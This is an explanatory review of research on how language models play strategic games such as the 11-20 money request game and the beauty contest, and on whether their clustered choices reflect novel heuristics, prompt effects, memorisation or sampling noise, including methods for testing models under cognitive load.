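# Testing whether language models use non-human heuristics in hard strategic games, and telling such heuristics from noise

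## What the question is, and the ideas needed to follow it

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Since about 2023, economists and computer scientists have had them play the games that experimenters use to study strategic thinking in people. A game here is any situation in which the value of a choice depends on what others choose. Researchers usually compare a model's choices with those of human subjects and with those that game theory derives for a fully rational player. Some now report choices that match neither. They argue that when a game is too hard for a model to reason through, the model falls back on a simple decision rule of its own.

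The 11-20 money request game, introduced in Arad and Rubinstein's *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (2012), shows why such a claim is hard to judge. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. Each receives that amount, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) gave this game to eight models from early 2024, in a thousand separate sessions each. Apart from GPT-3.5, the advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20, and some gave the same number in over 98 per cent of sessions. The typical human answer is 17, and the game-theoretic strategy is to randomise over six numbers. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) saw similar clusters on one or a few numbers in later models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7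 Sonnet. Why would a model, asked the same question a hundred times, keep giving nearly the same odd answer?

### Four explanations

One candidate is sampling noise, the variation between runs that arises because a model draws each piece of text at random. If a model is equally likely to choose any of ten numbers, chance alone can concentrate its answers on one number in a handful of runs, but practically never in a hundred independent runs. Noise can also mislead when a model follows a familiar rule but sometimes errs, because a researcher may read a new rule into the errors.

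A model's answer may also be a reaction to the prompt's wording. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would gain if both cooperated. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) read cooperation rates off the charts of an earlier experiment by Lorè and Heydari. GPT-4 cooperated in 0 of 300 runs when the prompt described a business meeting and in about 296 of 300 when it described a conversation between friends, although the payoffs were the same. The models in that experiment are old, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), a study of five commercial models, also reports large shifts in cooperation just from multiplying every payoff by a constant. If a cluster appears under one wording and vanishes in a payoff-equivalent version (the same game with different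 wording, labels or order of presentation), it is evidence about the prompt.

The model may instead be repeating a solution from its training data. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model handled textbook games by name but solved only 34 per cent of anonymous games with two actions per player, 18 per cent with three and 2 per cent with five. Perfectly regular play does not rule out this explanation. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three models cooperated every time in the named prisoner's dilemma, but in only 0 to 39 per cent of choices in randomly generated dilemmas.

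Here, a heuristic is a simple decision rule that uses only part of the available information and predicts choices in new cases. One example is the Endpoint rule, which is to choose the lowest or highest number in either the allowed range or the range that equilibrium play covers. If the experimenter changes the allowed range to 31-40, a model that applies the rule to that range will choose 31 or 40, while a model that has memorised "17" will have no memorised answer it can use.

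A rule may already be known. For example, game theorists have long studied maximin, which means choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. A heuristic is novel if it fits a model's play and matches no rule documented in human play or derived in game theory. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli claim to have found this kind of heuristic. The four explanations can also mix, since a particular wording may trigger recall.

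### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

A payoff matrix lists what each player gets for every combination of actions. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) had people and models play rock-paper-scissors with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The same scoring applies to both players, so the matrix below gives only the points of the row player, who picks the row while the opponent picks the column.

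| Row player's move | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Paper | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 3 | 0 |

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given what a player believes the others will do. Suppose the row player expects rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. Paper then earns 3 × ½ + 0 × ¼ − 1 × ¼ = 1.25 points on average, against 0.5 for rock and 0.25 for scissors, so paper is the best response. An action can be a best response even if the belief behind it is wrong, so a choice that looks irrational may be a sensible reply to a mistaken or unusually shrewd guess about the opponent.

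A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by deviating alone (*Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, 2026). Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in fixed actions, since at least one player could always gain by switching. It does have one in mixed strategies, which choose actions at random with fixed probabilities. In that equilibrium, each player plays each move with probability one third. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may mix.

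The 11-20 game also requires mixing. In equilibrium, every number in use must pay the same on average, or players would drop the worse ones. Asking for 20 pays 20 for certain. Asking for 19 pays 19 plus 20 times the probability that the other player asks for 20, so that probability must be 5 per cent. The same step gives 10 per cent for 19, 15 for 18, 20 for 17 and 25 for 16, which leaves 25 per cent for 15. Asking for 14 would then pay only 14 + 20 × 0.25 = 19, so nobody goes lower than 15. The equilibrium range is therefore 15 to 20, and a population of equilibrium players would show all six numbers. If a model answers 19 in every session, each answer is within the equilibrium range, but its answers as a whole are far from the equilibrium distribution.

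Wang and colleagues have players face the same opponent for 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, so a player can follow rules that depend on earlier rounds. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) sorts each move by its relation to the player's previous one: stay (rock, then rock), upgrade to the move that beats it (rock, then paper) or downgrade to the move that loses to it (rock, then scissors). A player who chooses each move with equal probability and ignores past rounds cannot be exploited, but also cannot take advantage of an opponent's habits.

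### Level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy

People rarely play equilibria in games they meet for the first time. Level-k reasoning describes what they do instead. A level-0 player does not reason about others, and a level-k player chooses the best response to a level k−1 player.

The standard illustration of level-k reasoning is the beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins a prize. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) uses the common version, where the fraction is two thirds. Level-0 players pick at random, so their guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects that average and guesses two thirds of it. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1, and so on, so a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k. As k rises, the guesses shrink towards 0,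 the only Nash equilibrium.

| Level | Beauty contest, two thirds of the average | 11-20 game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | random, 50 on average | 20 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 19 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 18 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 17 |

In the 11-20 game, level 0 asks for 20, the largest amount and the obvious choice. Each further level asks for one less than the level before it. Level 1 still asks for 19 if level 0 picks at random instead, a property Arad stressed in the abstract of the working paper. Against a random opponent, every number below 20 has a one-in-ten chance of the bonus, which adds 2 shekels on average, so asking for 19 pays an average of 21 while asking for 20 pays 20. Almost all of Arad and Rubinstein's human subjects showed at most three levels.

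In the beauty contest, each extra level of reasoning changes the guess by less, and a player can see the end point. In the 11-20 game, each extra level lowers the choice until it reaches 11. Nobody can undercut 11, so the best response to it is 20, and the cycle starts again. A model that keeps reasoning one step further therefore never settles on a number. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli chose the 11-20 game partly for this reason.

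The cognitive hierarchy model is a close variant. A step-k player believes the others are spread over all the lower steps, in proportions that follow a Poisson distribution (a standard distribution for counts) with mean τ. With τ = 1.5, a step-2 player in the beauty contest expects 40 per cent of the others to be at step 0 and 60 per cent at step 1. This player therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7, while a level-2 player would guess 22.2. The gap widens at the next step, where a step-3 player guesses about 23.9 and a level-3 player guesses 14.8.

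Fitting such models to data usually requires an allowance for mistakes. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives each level above 0 in its level-k model its own error rate, the probability that a player at that level picks something other than a best response. This is realistic, but a flexible enough error term can count almost any odd choice as a mistake, including one that follows a different rule.

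A single answer also fits several rules. In the 11-20 game, a request for 20 is the level-0 choice. It is also the maximin choice, because it guarantees 20 whatever the other player does, and the upper endpoint of both the allowed range and the equilibrium range. A request for 11 is both the lower endpoint of the allowed range and the level-9 choice. Repeating this one game any number of times cannot show which rule produced the answer.

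### Heuristics under load

Psychologists have long suspected that people rely on heuristics when thinking takes a lot of effort. To test this, they raise cognitive load, for instance by asking subjects to remember a string of digits while making a decision, or by setting a short deadline. Both leave less attention for the decision. If subjects' choices then move towards a simple rule, that rule is plausibly one they fall back on.

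For language models, load means the demand a task puts on reasoning. An experimenter can raise it by making the game harder, adding a second task or reducing the reasoning budget. The budget is the easiest of these to set, because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the experimenter can cap its length in tokens, the words and word fragments in which models process text. However, a cap may not always increase load. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) compares budgets of 8,192 and 16,384 tokens for three small Qwen models on three sets of tasks. Doubling the budget changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 2.6 percentage points, and none of the differences was significant, so these results give no good reason to treat the smaller budget as high load.

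### How a model samples an answer

At each step a language model computes a score for every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. With z_i for the score of token i, the probability of drawing it is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them, and at 0 the model always takes the token with the highest score. Suppose the only possible tokens are "19" and "17", and the score of "19" is higher by 2. The model then answers 19 in 88 per cent of runs at a temperature of 1, 98 per cent at 0.5 and 99.97 per cent at 0.25. A low temperature can therefore make a moderate tendency look like a fixed rule.

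The clusters in the 11-20 game don't seem to be mainly of this kind. Gao and colleagues ran their sessions at a temperature of 0.5 and got about the same results at 1. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli raised the temperature from 0.25 to 0.75 without much effect on the pattern. Kader and Lee asked each model each question a hundred times in independent prompts, and report that temperatures of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 made little difference to the depth of reasoning they measured.

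The model also draws its reasoning tokens at random, so two runs can diverge early, follow different arguments and end at different numbers, even if the final draw is close to certain in each. When they end at the same number anyway, the final draw alone cannot explain the agreement.

Game theorists have a noise model called quantal response, in which players choose better actions more often, but not always. Its usual formula has the same form as the one above, with expected payoffs in place of token scores. But temperature acts on tokens regardless of what they are worth in the game, so a model's mistakes that lose little payoff are not guaranteed to be more common than those that lose a lot.

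### Why the answer matters

Researchers and market-research firms already use models as stand-ins for human subjects, or "silicon samples". *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes this practice in surveys, experiments and interactive settings, and *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) classifies 52 empirical papers as advocating it. If nearly all of a thousand simulated subjects ask for 19 shekels, they provide little more information than one subject would. If the prompt's wording causes this agreement, a researcher can at least vary the prompt and report the spread. A rule that no human follows is a worse problem, because it may produce plausible averages in familiar games and wrong ones in the new situations where simulation would be most useful.

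Companies also deploy models as agents that negotiate or trade on someone's behalf. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes models as surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest and surprisingly poor at games that require coordination. Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, and they think current behavioural evaluations offer limited guidance on the risks of deployment.

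Following a stable rule is especially risky here because the opponent can learn it. If a model always asks for 19, an opponent can ask for 18 and collect 38 shekels every time, while the model gets 19. With equilibrium play, each would get 20 on average.

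## The 2025 study that reported new heuristics

The claim that language models make up their own heuristics in hard games comes mainly from a preprint that Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli posted in October 2025. They asked more broadly whether a model forms a belief about its opponent, works out what each action would earn under that belief, and picks the best one. They used heuristics to explain what models do when this process doesn't lead to a single answer.

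The study tested eight models: OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Qwen 3-32b, and Mistral 3.2-24b. The main runs used a temperature of 0.25. All eight date from around early 2025 and are several generations behind the models of late 2026.

### The games and the measures

Each model played three games. One is a beauty contest with unusual numbers, in which 11 players each pick a number from 1,250 to 8,761 and whoever comes closest to 90 per cent of the average wins. Level 0 guesses the midpoint, about 5,006, and each further level multiplies the guess by 0.9. Level 3 guesses about 3,649, level 4 guesses about 3,284, and the guess reaches the minimum of 1,250 at level 14. Having memorised the answers 33 and 22 from the textbook version doesn't help a model here.

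The second game is the 11-20 game in close to its original wording. The third is a new game, presented only as a table of payoffs. Each player has six actions labeled with letters, and the two players receive equal payoffs in each cell. Since the researchers made up the table, a model is unlikely to have seen its solution in training.

The study used three measures to score choices. Regret is how much less a choice earns than the best response to the opponent described in the prompt. In the 11-20 game, against an opponent who asks for 20 shekels, asking for 19 earns 39 and asking for 20 earns 20, so asking for 20 has a regret of 19. Implied depth is the level k whose predicted choice matches the model's. The third measure is whether a choice lies in the equilibrium support, the set of actions that the mixed equilibrium uses (15 to 20 in this game).

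### Best responses to a known level

In the first set of runs, the prompt gave the opponent's level, explained the level-k chain from level 0 upwards and told the model to use it. With this help, models regularly chose best responses at whatever depth the researchers set. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli attribute most of the errors to weak arithmetic. Longer outputs were not more accurate, so a lack of space for reasoning doesn't seem to explain the errors.

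In the beauty contest, accuracy often improved meaningfully when the researchers accepted answers within 10 per cent of the correct one. That allowance is generous, because each level's guess is 10 per cent below the previous one, so a model that went one level too deep would land exactly at the limit.

Newer models can also do this. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) changes the 11-20 game so that players ask for 50 to 70. A player gets a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly two less than the other player, or 8 for asking for one less. Level 0 asks for 70 and each level above it asks for two less, so levels 0 to 10 all make different choices. When the prompt described the opponent's level, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose exactly the right number in 88.5 to 91 per cent of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 49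 per cent and was within one level of the right answer in 99 per cent. Its individual best responses were mostly correct, but it tended to stop one step early.

### How far models reason on their own

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli then removed the opponent's level from the prompt. They ran each model 100 times in the contest with 1,250 to 8,761 and had it write out its reasoning in steps. Six of the eight models most often ended at level 3 or 4, while o3-mini most often ended at level 9 and Mistral at level 1.

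Some models also reasoned past the answer they finally gave. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking wrote at least one step beyond its final answer in 37 per cent of runs, compared with 28 per cent for the same model without thinking and 21 per cent for o3. In one of these runs, Claude worked out 3,285, noted that most players would stop earlier and chose 3,650.

The researchers conclude that models limit their own depth of reasoning, which is a fair reading because the same models had gone deeper on request. However, the prompt published for these runs described the other participants as human. People rarely go past level 3, so stopping at level 3 or 4 may just be a good strategy against them. The researchers also consider this possibility, and suggest that models have learned from their training data how people tend to play.

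The models' own labels are unreliable because the prompt defined level 0 as a player who assumes that others choose randomly, which is level 1 in the usual numbering and in the study's other prompts. Claude called 3,650 level 3 in one published excerpt and level 2 in another. Inferring the depth of reasoning from the number avoids this problem.

Another set of runs used the textbook contest (guesses from 0 to 100, with a target of two thirds of the average) and varied the opponents. The table gives each model's most common level, or "limit" if the model went straight to the equilibrium of 0.

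| Model | 90 per cent contest, human opponents | Two-thirds contest, human opponents | Two-thirds contest, LLM opponents | Two-thirds contest, expert opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3 | 2 | limit | limit |
| o3-mini | 9 | 2 | limit | limit |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 3 | 2 | 4 | limit |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | limit |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4 | 4 | limit | limit |
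| Qwen 3-32b | 4 | 3 | limit | limit |
| Mistral 3.2-24b | 1 | 2 | limit | 5 |

All eight models chose 0 when the prompt described the opponents as "yourself". That makes sense, because players who all reason identically will pick the same number, and 0 is the only equilibrium. Some traces for LLM opponents contain a more elaborate argument that other LLMs will think one level deeper than people, so the model should go one level deeper than those LLMs. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) also compared human and AI opponents in this contest and reached the conclusion in its title.

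These shifts are good evidence that the answers depend on the opponent. They are weaker evidence for a stable limit on depth, since o3-mini reached level 9 against humans in one contest and level 2 in the other. Kader and Lee found a similar change in o1-preview, whose estimated average depth fell from 4.4 steps to about 1 when the target changed from two thirds of the average to four thirds. With the four-thirds target, the best guesses rise towards 100 instead of falling towards 0.

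Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, offers another explanation for the stopping point. Teo ran Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a beauty contest and in a repeated game where players contribute to a common pot. People's contributions decline over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. Teo argues that a model retrieves a level associated with the type of game, and that the model's size determines this level. The paper is a working draft on one older family of models, so it is weak evidence about the eight models here, but it shows that a steady level need not come from reflection about the opponent.

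### Play in the 11-20 game

The argument for heuristics rests largely on the 11-20 game, where Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found no sign that the models' choices followed the game's cycle of undercutting.

The researchers compared the models' choices with the mixed equilibrium when the opponents were experts, and with Arad and Rubinstein's human data when the opponents were human. One measure was the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. Against experts, this distance ranged from 0.50 for DeepSeek R1 to 0.96 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking. A model that always gave the same number would score at least 0.75, because no number has a probability above 25 per cent in equilibrium. R1, Mistral, o3-mini and o3 scored below 0.75, so they must have chosen more than one number. Against humans, the distance ranged from 0.57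 for o3 to 0.87 for Mistral, so no model came close to reproducing human play.

Another of the study's measures, the earth mover's distance, also reflects how far the answers would have to move to match the equilibrium. A model that always asked for 20 would score 3.25, and one that always asked for 11 would score 5.75. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking scored 5.35 and DeepSeek V3 scored 5.09. Only answers concentrated at or very near 11 can produce scores that high.

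These two models look like the best candidates for the Endpoint rule. Asking for 11 is also a costly mistake against an expert who plays the equilibrium. The expert never asks for 12, so 11 earns exactly 11 shekels, while any number from 15 to 20 earns 20 on average. But a model could also reach 11 through unfinished level-k reasoning rather than a new rule, by undercutting step by step until it runs out of numbers and not taking the last step back up to 20.

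The models that stayed within the equilibrium range had zero regret, since all six numbers give the same payoff against such an expert. *GENSTRAT* (2026) reports a similar result for a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra. In 24 games with known equilibria, it picked a zero-regret action 99 per cent of the time but did not randomise as the equilibria require.

Models may also be unable to randomise. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open-weight models. One task had no opponent, and the prompt told the model to choose one letter with a given probability and another otherwise. No model did this reliably without a random number generator. Access to one helped a lot, but most models remained exploitable in an actual game. So when a 2025 model keeps answering 15, it may be following a rule that selects 15, or the repetition may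 be a failed attempt to randomise.

### From concentrated choices to invented rules

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli describe the rules they found, such as picking the minimum, maximum or middle option, as "stable, model-specific, and distinct from known human biases", and as shortcuts "that LLMs invent for a task". In the 11-20 game, the models' choices concentrated on 11, 19 and 20, or on 15, the lowest number in the equilibrium range.

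The study measured how concentrated the models' choices were, along with some features of the text they wrote. The claims that a rule produces this concentration and that the models invented the rule are inferences. The description "stable" has some support, since the pattern held over repeated runs and at a temperature of 0.75. But the researchers also note that a model that picks the lower end of the allowed range in one kind of reasoning doesn't necessarily pick an end of the equilibrium range in another, which makes it hard to predict what a given model will do in a new game. The study doesn't derive a rule from one set of games and test its predictions on others. It also doesn't systematically compare endpoint choices with known rules, so it doesn't establish whether those choices are new.

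The most direct evidence for a rule comes from the models' own explanations. In one, o3-mini writes that every number from 15 to 20 pays the same, and that "the natural focal point is the lowest element, 15". In another, it calls 15 the conservative choice, which is odd because 15 guarantees only 15 shekels while 20 guarantees 20. All the published excerpts in which a model explains a focal choice in this game come from o3-mini, so they are weak evidence of why the other seven models chose as they did.

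The researchers also searched 500 traces per model from the 11-20 game for four keywords and counted how often the choice in those traces fell within the equilibrium range. The counts for "Nash" were as follows.

| Model | Traces that mention "Nash" | Of these, choice from 15 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 345 | 332 (96 per cent) |
| o3-mini | 303 | 258 (85 per cent) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 55 | 43 (78 per cent) |
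| DeepSeek V3 | 466 | 103 (22 per cent) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 177 | 28 (16 per cent) |

R1 and o3-mini mention equilibrium alongside choices that fit it, but V3 and Claude without thinking mostly mention it alongside choices that don't, so the keyword is a poor sign of how a model reached its answer. Claude without thinking also mentioned cycles in 198 traces and chose outside the range in 150 of them, which is some evidence against the idea that it simply failed to notice the way back up from 11. The counts for o3, Qwen and Mistral are zero for all four keywords, probably because these models returned little text to search.

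A model's stated reasons can also differ from what it represents internally. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined the internal states of three open-weight models and found that their internal beliefs can be substantially more accurate than the beliefs they state.

In Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's runs, Qwen models of different sizes all favoured 11, 19 and 20, but mainly the larger one also concentrated on the range from 15 to 20. They saw the same pattern in Google's Gemini family. To explain this, they suggest that larger models carry out longer chains of reasoning internally before they write anything. This is speculation, because they measured only choices and text, and larger models also differ in what they have memorised about game theory.

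Whether an answer counts as a heuristic or as noise can depend on the analyst's categories. When Kader and Lee fitted a level-k model to their own 11-20 runs, they allowed levels up to 4, where a player asks for 16, and counted every answer of 15 or below as random, partly because few human subjects choose such numbers. They therefore treated an answer of 15 as noise, while the other study treated it as a sign of a focal-point rule.

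### Controls, gaps and later tests

The study does rule out some simple explanations. The matrix was new, so the models are unlikely to have simply recalled a solution to that game. Testing at a second temperature rules out a low setting as the only cause of the clusters. Varying the opponents in the beauty contest shows that the models weren't just repeating a fixed answer.

The gaps matter more for the claim about heuristics. No human subjects played the new matrix, so nobody knows whether people would choose differently in it. Results from a single matrix also can't show whether the model follows a general rule or is responding to that matrix's particular payoffs. The study reports no runs with renamed or reordered actions. The prompts it prints explain level-k reasoning to the model, which may create some of the reasoning that the study then detects. It prints no prompt for the runs of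 the 11-20 game against human and expert opponents, which are the runs used for the comparison with the equilibrium.

"Increasing complexity" is also a loose description of what the researchers varied. They compared the beauty contest, where reasoning converges, with the 11-20 game, where it doesn't, rather than making one game harder in steps. These games differ in many other ways, which the researchers don't list as a limitation. The limitations they do list are the effect of adding players (early evidence pointed to shallower reasoning), the effect of context on beliefs about opponents, and their reliance on traces that may not be faithful.

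Results from newer models show why the order of the options needs checking. Foster used matching pennies, a two-action game in which one player wants the players' actions to match and the other wants them to differ. In the version where equilibrium play is an even split for both players, Foster reversed the order of the actions in half of the prompts. The three commercial models, playing the matching side with reasoning on, each chose the first-listed action in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. Pooled over both orders, these replies look like a fifty-fifty mix, but with only one order they would look like a strong preference for one of the actions.

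The preprint is still in its first version, and nobody seems to have published a reply or rerun its prompts on 2026 models. The closest later test of the Endpoint rule is a second condition in Zhang and Sarkar's experiment, in which the model had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past choices. Against a level-9 opponent, whose typical request is 52, they scored 50, the lowest number allowed, as correct. With the least noisy opponents, the four models instead asked for 70, the highest number allowed, in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back on the level-0 choice, but it would also fit the Endpoint rule.

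However, the models' apparent retreat to an endpoint may have a simpler explanation, which is that asking for 70 was a sensible response to the opponent's record. The simulated opponents made errors, and by the paper's formula, this one asked for 52 only about 76 per cent of the time. Asking for 50 then yields 50 + 24 × 0.76, or about 68 on average, while asking for 70 always yields 70. Against a level-8 opponent, the undercutting choice of 52 still yields about 72 on average, and the models mostly chose it. They switched to 70 when undercutting began to yield less than that.

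## How to put a model under load, and how to check that it worked

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli claim that models turn to heuristics when a game is too hard to reason through. Testing this claim means making the same task harder in steps and checking whether the model's choices change. Psychologists and economists have done this with people for decades, but their methods don't carry over directly to models.

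### Load in human experiments

In *Cognitive load in the multi-player prisoner's dilemma game*, Duffy and Smith (2013) tested the effect of memory load on 48 students, who played in fixed groups of four for 30 rounds. With x cooperators in the group, a cooperator earned 20x points and a defector earned 20x + 40. Everyone therefore got 80 points if all cooperated and 40 if all defected, but any single player gained 20 by switching to defection. Before each round, 28 of the students memorised a seven-digit number, which is near the limit of most people's memory, and the other 20 memorised a two-digit number.

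The students who had to remember two digits defected more near the end of the game, when there was little future cooperation to protect. They were also better at adjusting their choices to earlier rounds. Students earned money only in rounds where they recalled the number correctly, so they had a reason to focus on remembering it first and give the game whatever attention remained. Cappelletti, Güth and Ploner found no effect of memory load in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split of money and the other accepts or rejects it. Duffy and Smith think the difference probably comes from how the two studies paid for the memory task.

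More load doesn't always make reasoning shallower, even in people. In *Cognitive load and strategic sophistication*, Allred, Duffy and Smith (2014) had subjects remember three or nine binary digits while playing several games once each, including the beauty contest and the 11-20 game. They found a non-monotonic relationship between load and strategic sophistication.

### Ways to load a model

A memorised number takes up part of a person's limited working memory, but a model can access a number in its prompt whenever it produces a token, so seven extra digits use almost none of its capacity. A deadline alone has no effect either, because the model does about the same amount of computation per token regardless of the time limit. To put a model under load, the experimenter has to add work or limit the computation available for it, and every way of doing this also changes something else.

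| Way to raise load | What it changes | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Larger action set | Number of options to compare | Length of the prompt; how often a random choice hits an endpoint |
| Longer or endless chain of best responses | Number of reasoning steps | Amount of arithmetic; which opponents seem plausible |
| Hidden information | Number of situations to consider | The best action; length of the rules |
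| Longer history | Number of past moves to track | Evidence about the opponent, which can make the choice easier |
| Second task | Computation outside the game | Clutter in the prompt |
| Smaller reasoning budget | Length of the written reasoning | Number of answers cut off |

Some of these side effects are avoidable. For example, an experimenter can enlarge the 11-20 game without changing its equilibrium. If players may ask for any amount from 1 to 20, undercutting can continue for 19 steps instead of 9, but the equilibrium still uses only 15 to 20, with the same probabilities. Raising the bonus from 20 to 50 shekels does change the equilibrium, which then covers all ten numbers from 11 to 20.

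### A second task

In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) developed a method, outside game theory, for giving a model a second task. The models read sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and answered yes-or-no questions about who did what. When people are short of attention, they tend to read such sentences as if they made sense, in this case as saying that the bartender blended the cocktail. To create load, the researchers alternated the words of the sentence with the terms of addition problems, and the model had to solve the problems and answer the question.

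One control gives the model the plain sentence. The other gives it the same jumble of words and numbers as the test but tells it to ignore the sums, which separates the effect of doing arithmetic from the effect of a messy prompt. For GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, the accuracy gap between sensible and absurd sentences tended to be larger when they did the sums than in either control, though o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100 per cent accuracy. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, the jumble alone lowered accuracy, and doing the sums had no clear further effect. Without the second control, all seven models would have seemed to react to the sums.

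An earlier experiment by Asami and Sugawara made the sentences longer instead. Accuracy fell about equally for sensible and absurd sentences, so the task had become harder, but there was no sign of a new strategy. Nie and colleagues found that accuracy falls as payoff matrices grow, which does not by itself show a new strategy either, since a model can fail more often while still using the same one.

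Emura and Sugawara also analysed only sentence types that a model understood at least 80 per cent of the time without load, so failures under load aren't just failures to understand. They dropped trials with wrong sums to make sure that the model had done the second task, but this may also remove the trials with the heaviest load. Among the 14 people who remained after similar exclusions, the gap between sensible and absurd sentences was 6.4 percentage points with the sums, 2.5 with plain sentences and 3.5 with the jumble. The sample was too small for significance tests, but the direction matches earlier human studies. The models' fallback is therefore a known human strategy. The experiment supports the idea that load can change a model's strategy, but not that models invent new ones.

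A version for games could place sums between the words of the rules and compare runs where the model solves them with runs where it ignores them. Models that write out their reasoning may avoid this load by finishing the sums first and then reasoning about the game as usual.

### Harder games on a measured scale

*GENSTRAT* makes the games themselves harder. It is a program that generates two-player card games with betting, in which each player sees only some of the cards and one player's gain is the other's loss. In one game, the deck has eight cards and each player starts with three cards and ten chips. Between betting rounds, a player can peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50 per cent chance of having to pay a chip. Kings subtract three points from the final hand. Since the games are new, a model is very unlikely to have memorised their solutions. The researchers generated 12,351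 games, kept 2,000 that passed checks for balance and playability, and picked 50 that differed from one another as much as possible.

They scored each game on five axes of complexity:

- State space is the number of distinct situations that a player can face.
- Temporal contingency is how much the comparison between actions depends on later play and unseen cards.
- Opponent dependence is how much that comparison depends on who the opponent is.
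- Information is how much a player gains by taking its own cards into account when planning.
- Precision is how much a player loses by choosing a close alternative to the best action.

All five scores come from simulated play by simple strategies, without any language model results. For temporal contingency, the simulation works out what each action earns in many contexts, where a context is a combination of unseen cards, an opponent and the player's own later moves. It then splits the variance of these earnings into three parts. V_a comes from some actions being better on average, V_c from some contexts being better whatever the player does, and V_ac from the context changing how the actions compare. The score is the average, over the decisions in the game, of

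$$\frac{V_{ac}}{V_a + V_c + V_{ac}}$$

The score is 0 if the difference between any two actions is the same in every context. But a high score doesn't always mean a game requires planning. A single guess at a hidden coin flip would score 1, because the right guess depends entirely on the coin.

Twelve models then played 40,412 matches. Each pair played every deal twice, swapping seats. The gap between the best and worst model was 3.3 chips per game over all 50 games and 5.6 on the eight hardest, or 1.7 times as wide. But the researchers chose those eight using a combined score whose weights they had fitted to the models' results. This favours games that separate the models. The ratio was still 1.6 when they fitted the weights on half of the games and tested them on the other half, and when they chose the games by temporal contingency alone. With a plain average of the five axes, it was only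 about 1.2.

The hard games also had larger stakes. After the researchers divided each game's results by the spread of its payoffs under random play, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.35, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.23 to 1.50. Harder games still seem to separate the models more, but by about a third rather than 70 per cent.

Rulebook length was another confound. The rulebooks ran from about 8,600 to almost 39,000 characters, and games with larger state spaces (more possible situations) tended to have longer ones. Llama 3.3 lost an extra 0.51 chips per game for each standard deviation increase in state space, but only 0.20 after the researchers controlled for length, so much of its apparent trouble with larger games may have come from the longer text. Controlling for length hardly changed the results for temporal contingency.

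In a separate test, the researchers ran four models at low and high reasoning effort on identical deals. At high effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 0.53 more chips per game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.37, GPT-5.4 0.19 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.06. Only the gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro was significant, and it is based on three games. The token caps in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* also had small effects.

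### Checking that the load took effect

Duffy and Smith asked their students how hard the number was to recall, and those given seven digits reported more difficulty. A model's answer to such a question would be weak evidence that the load worked, so the check has to use the model's behaviour.

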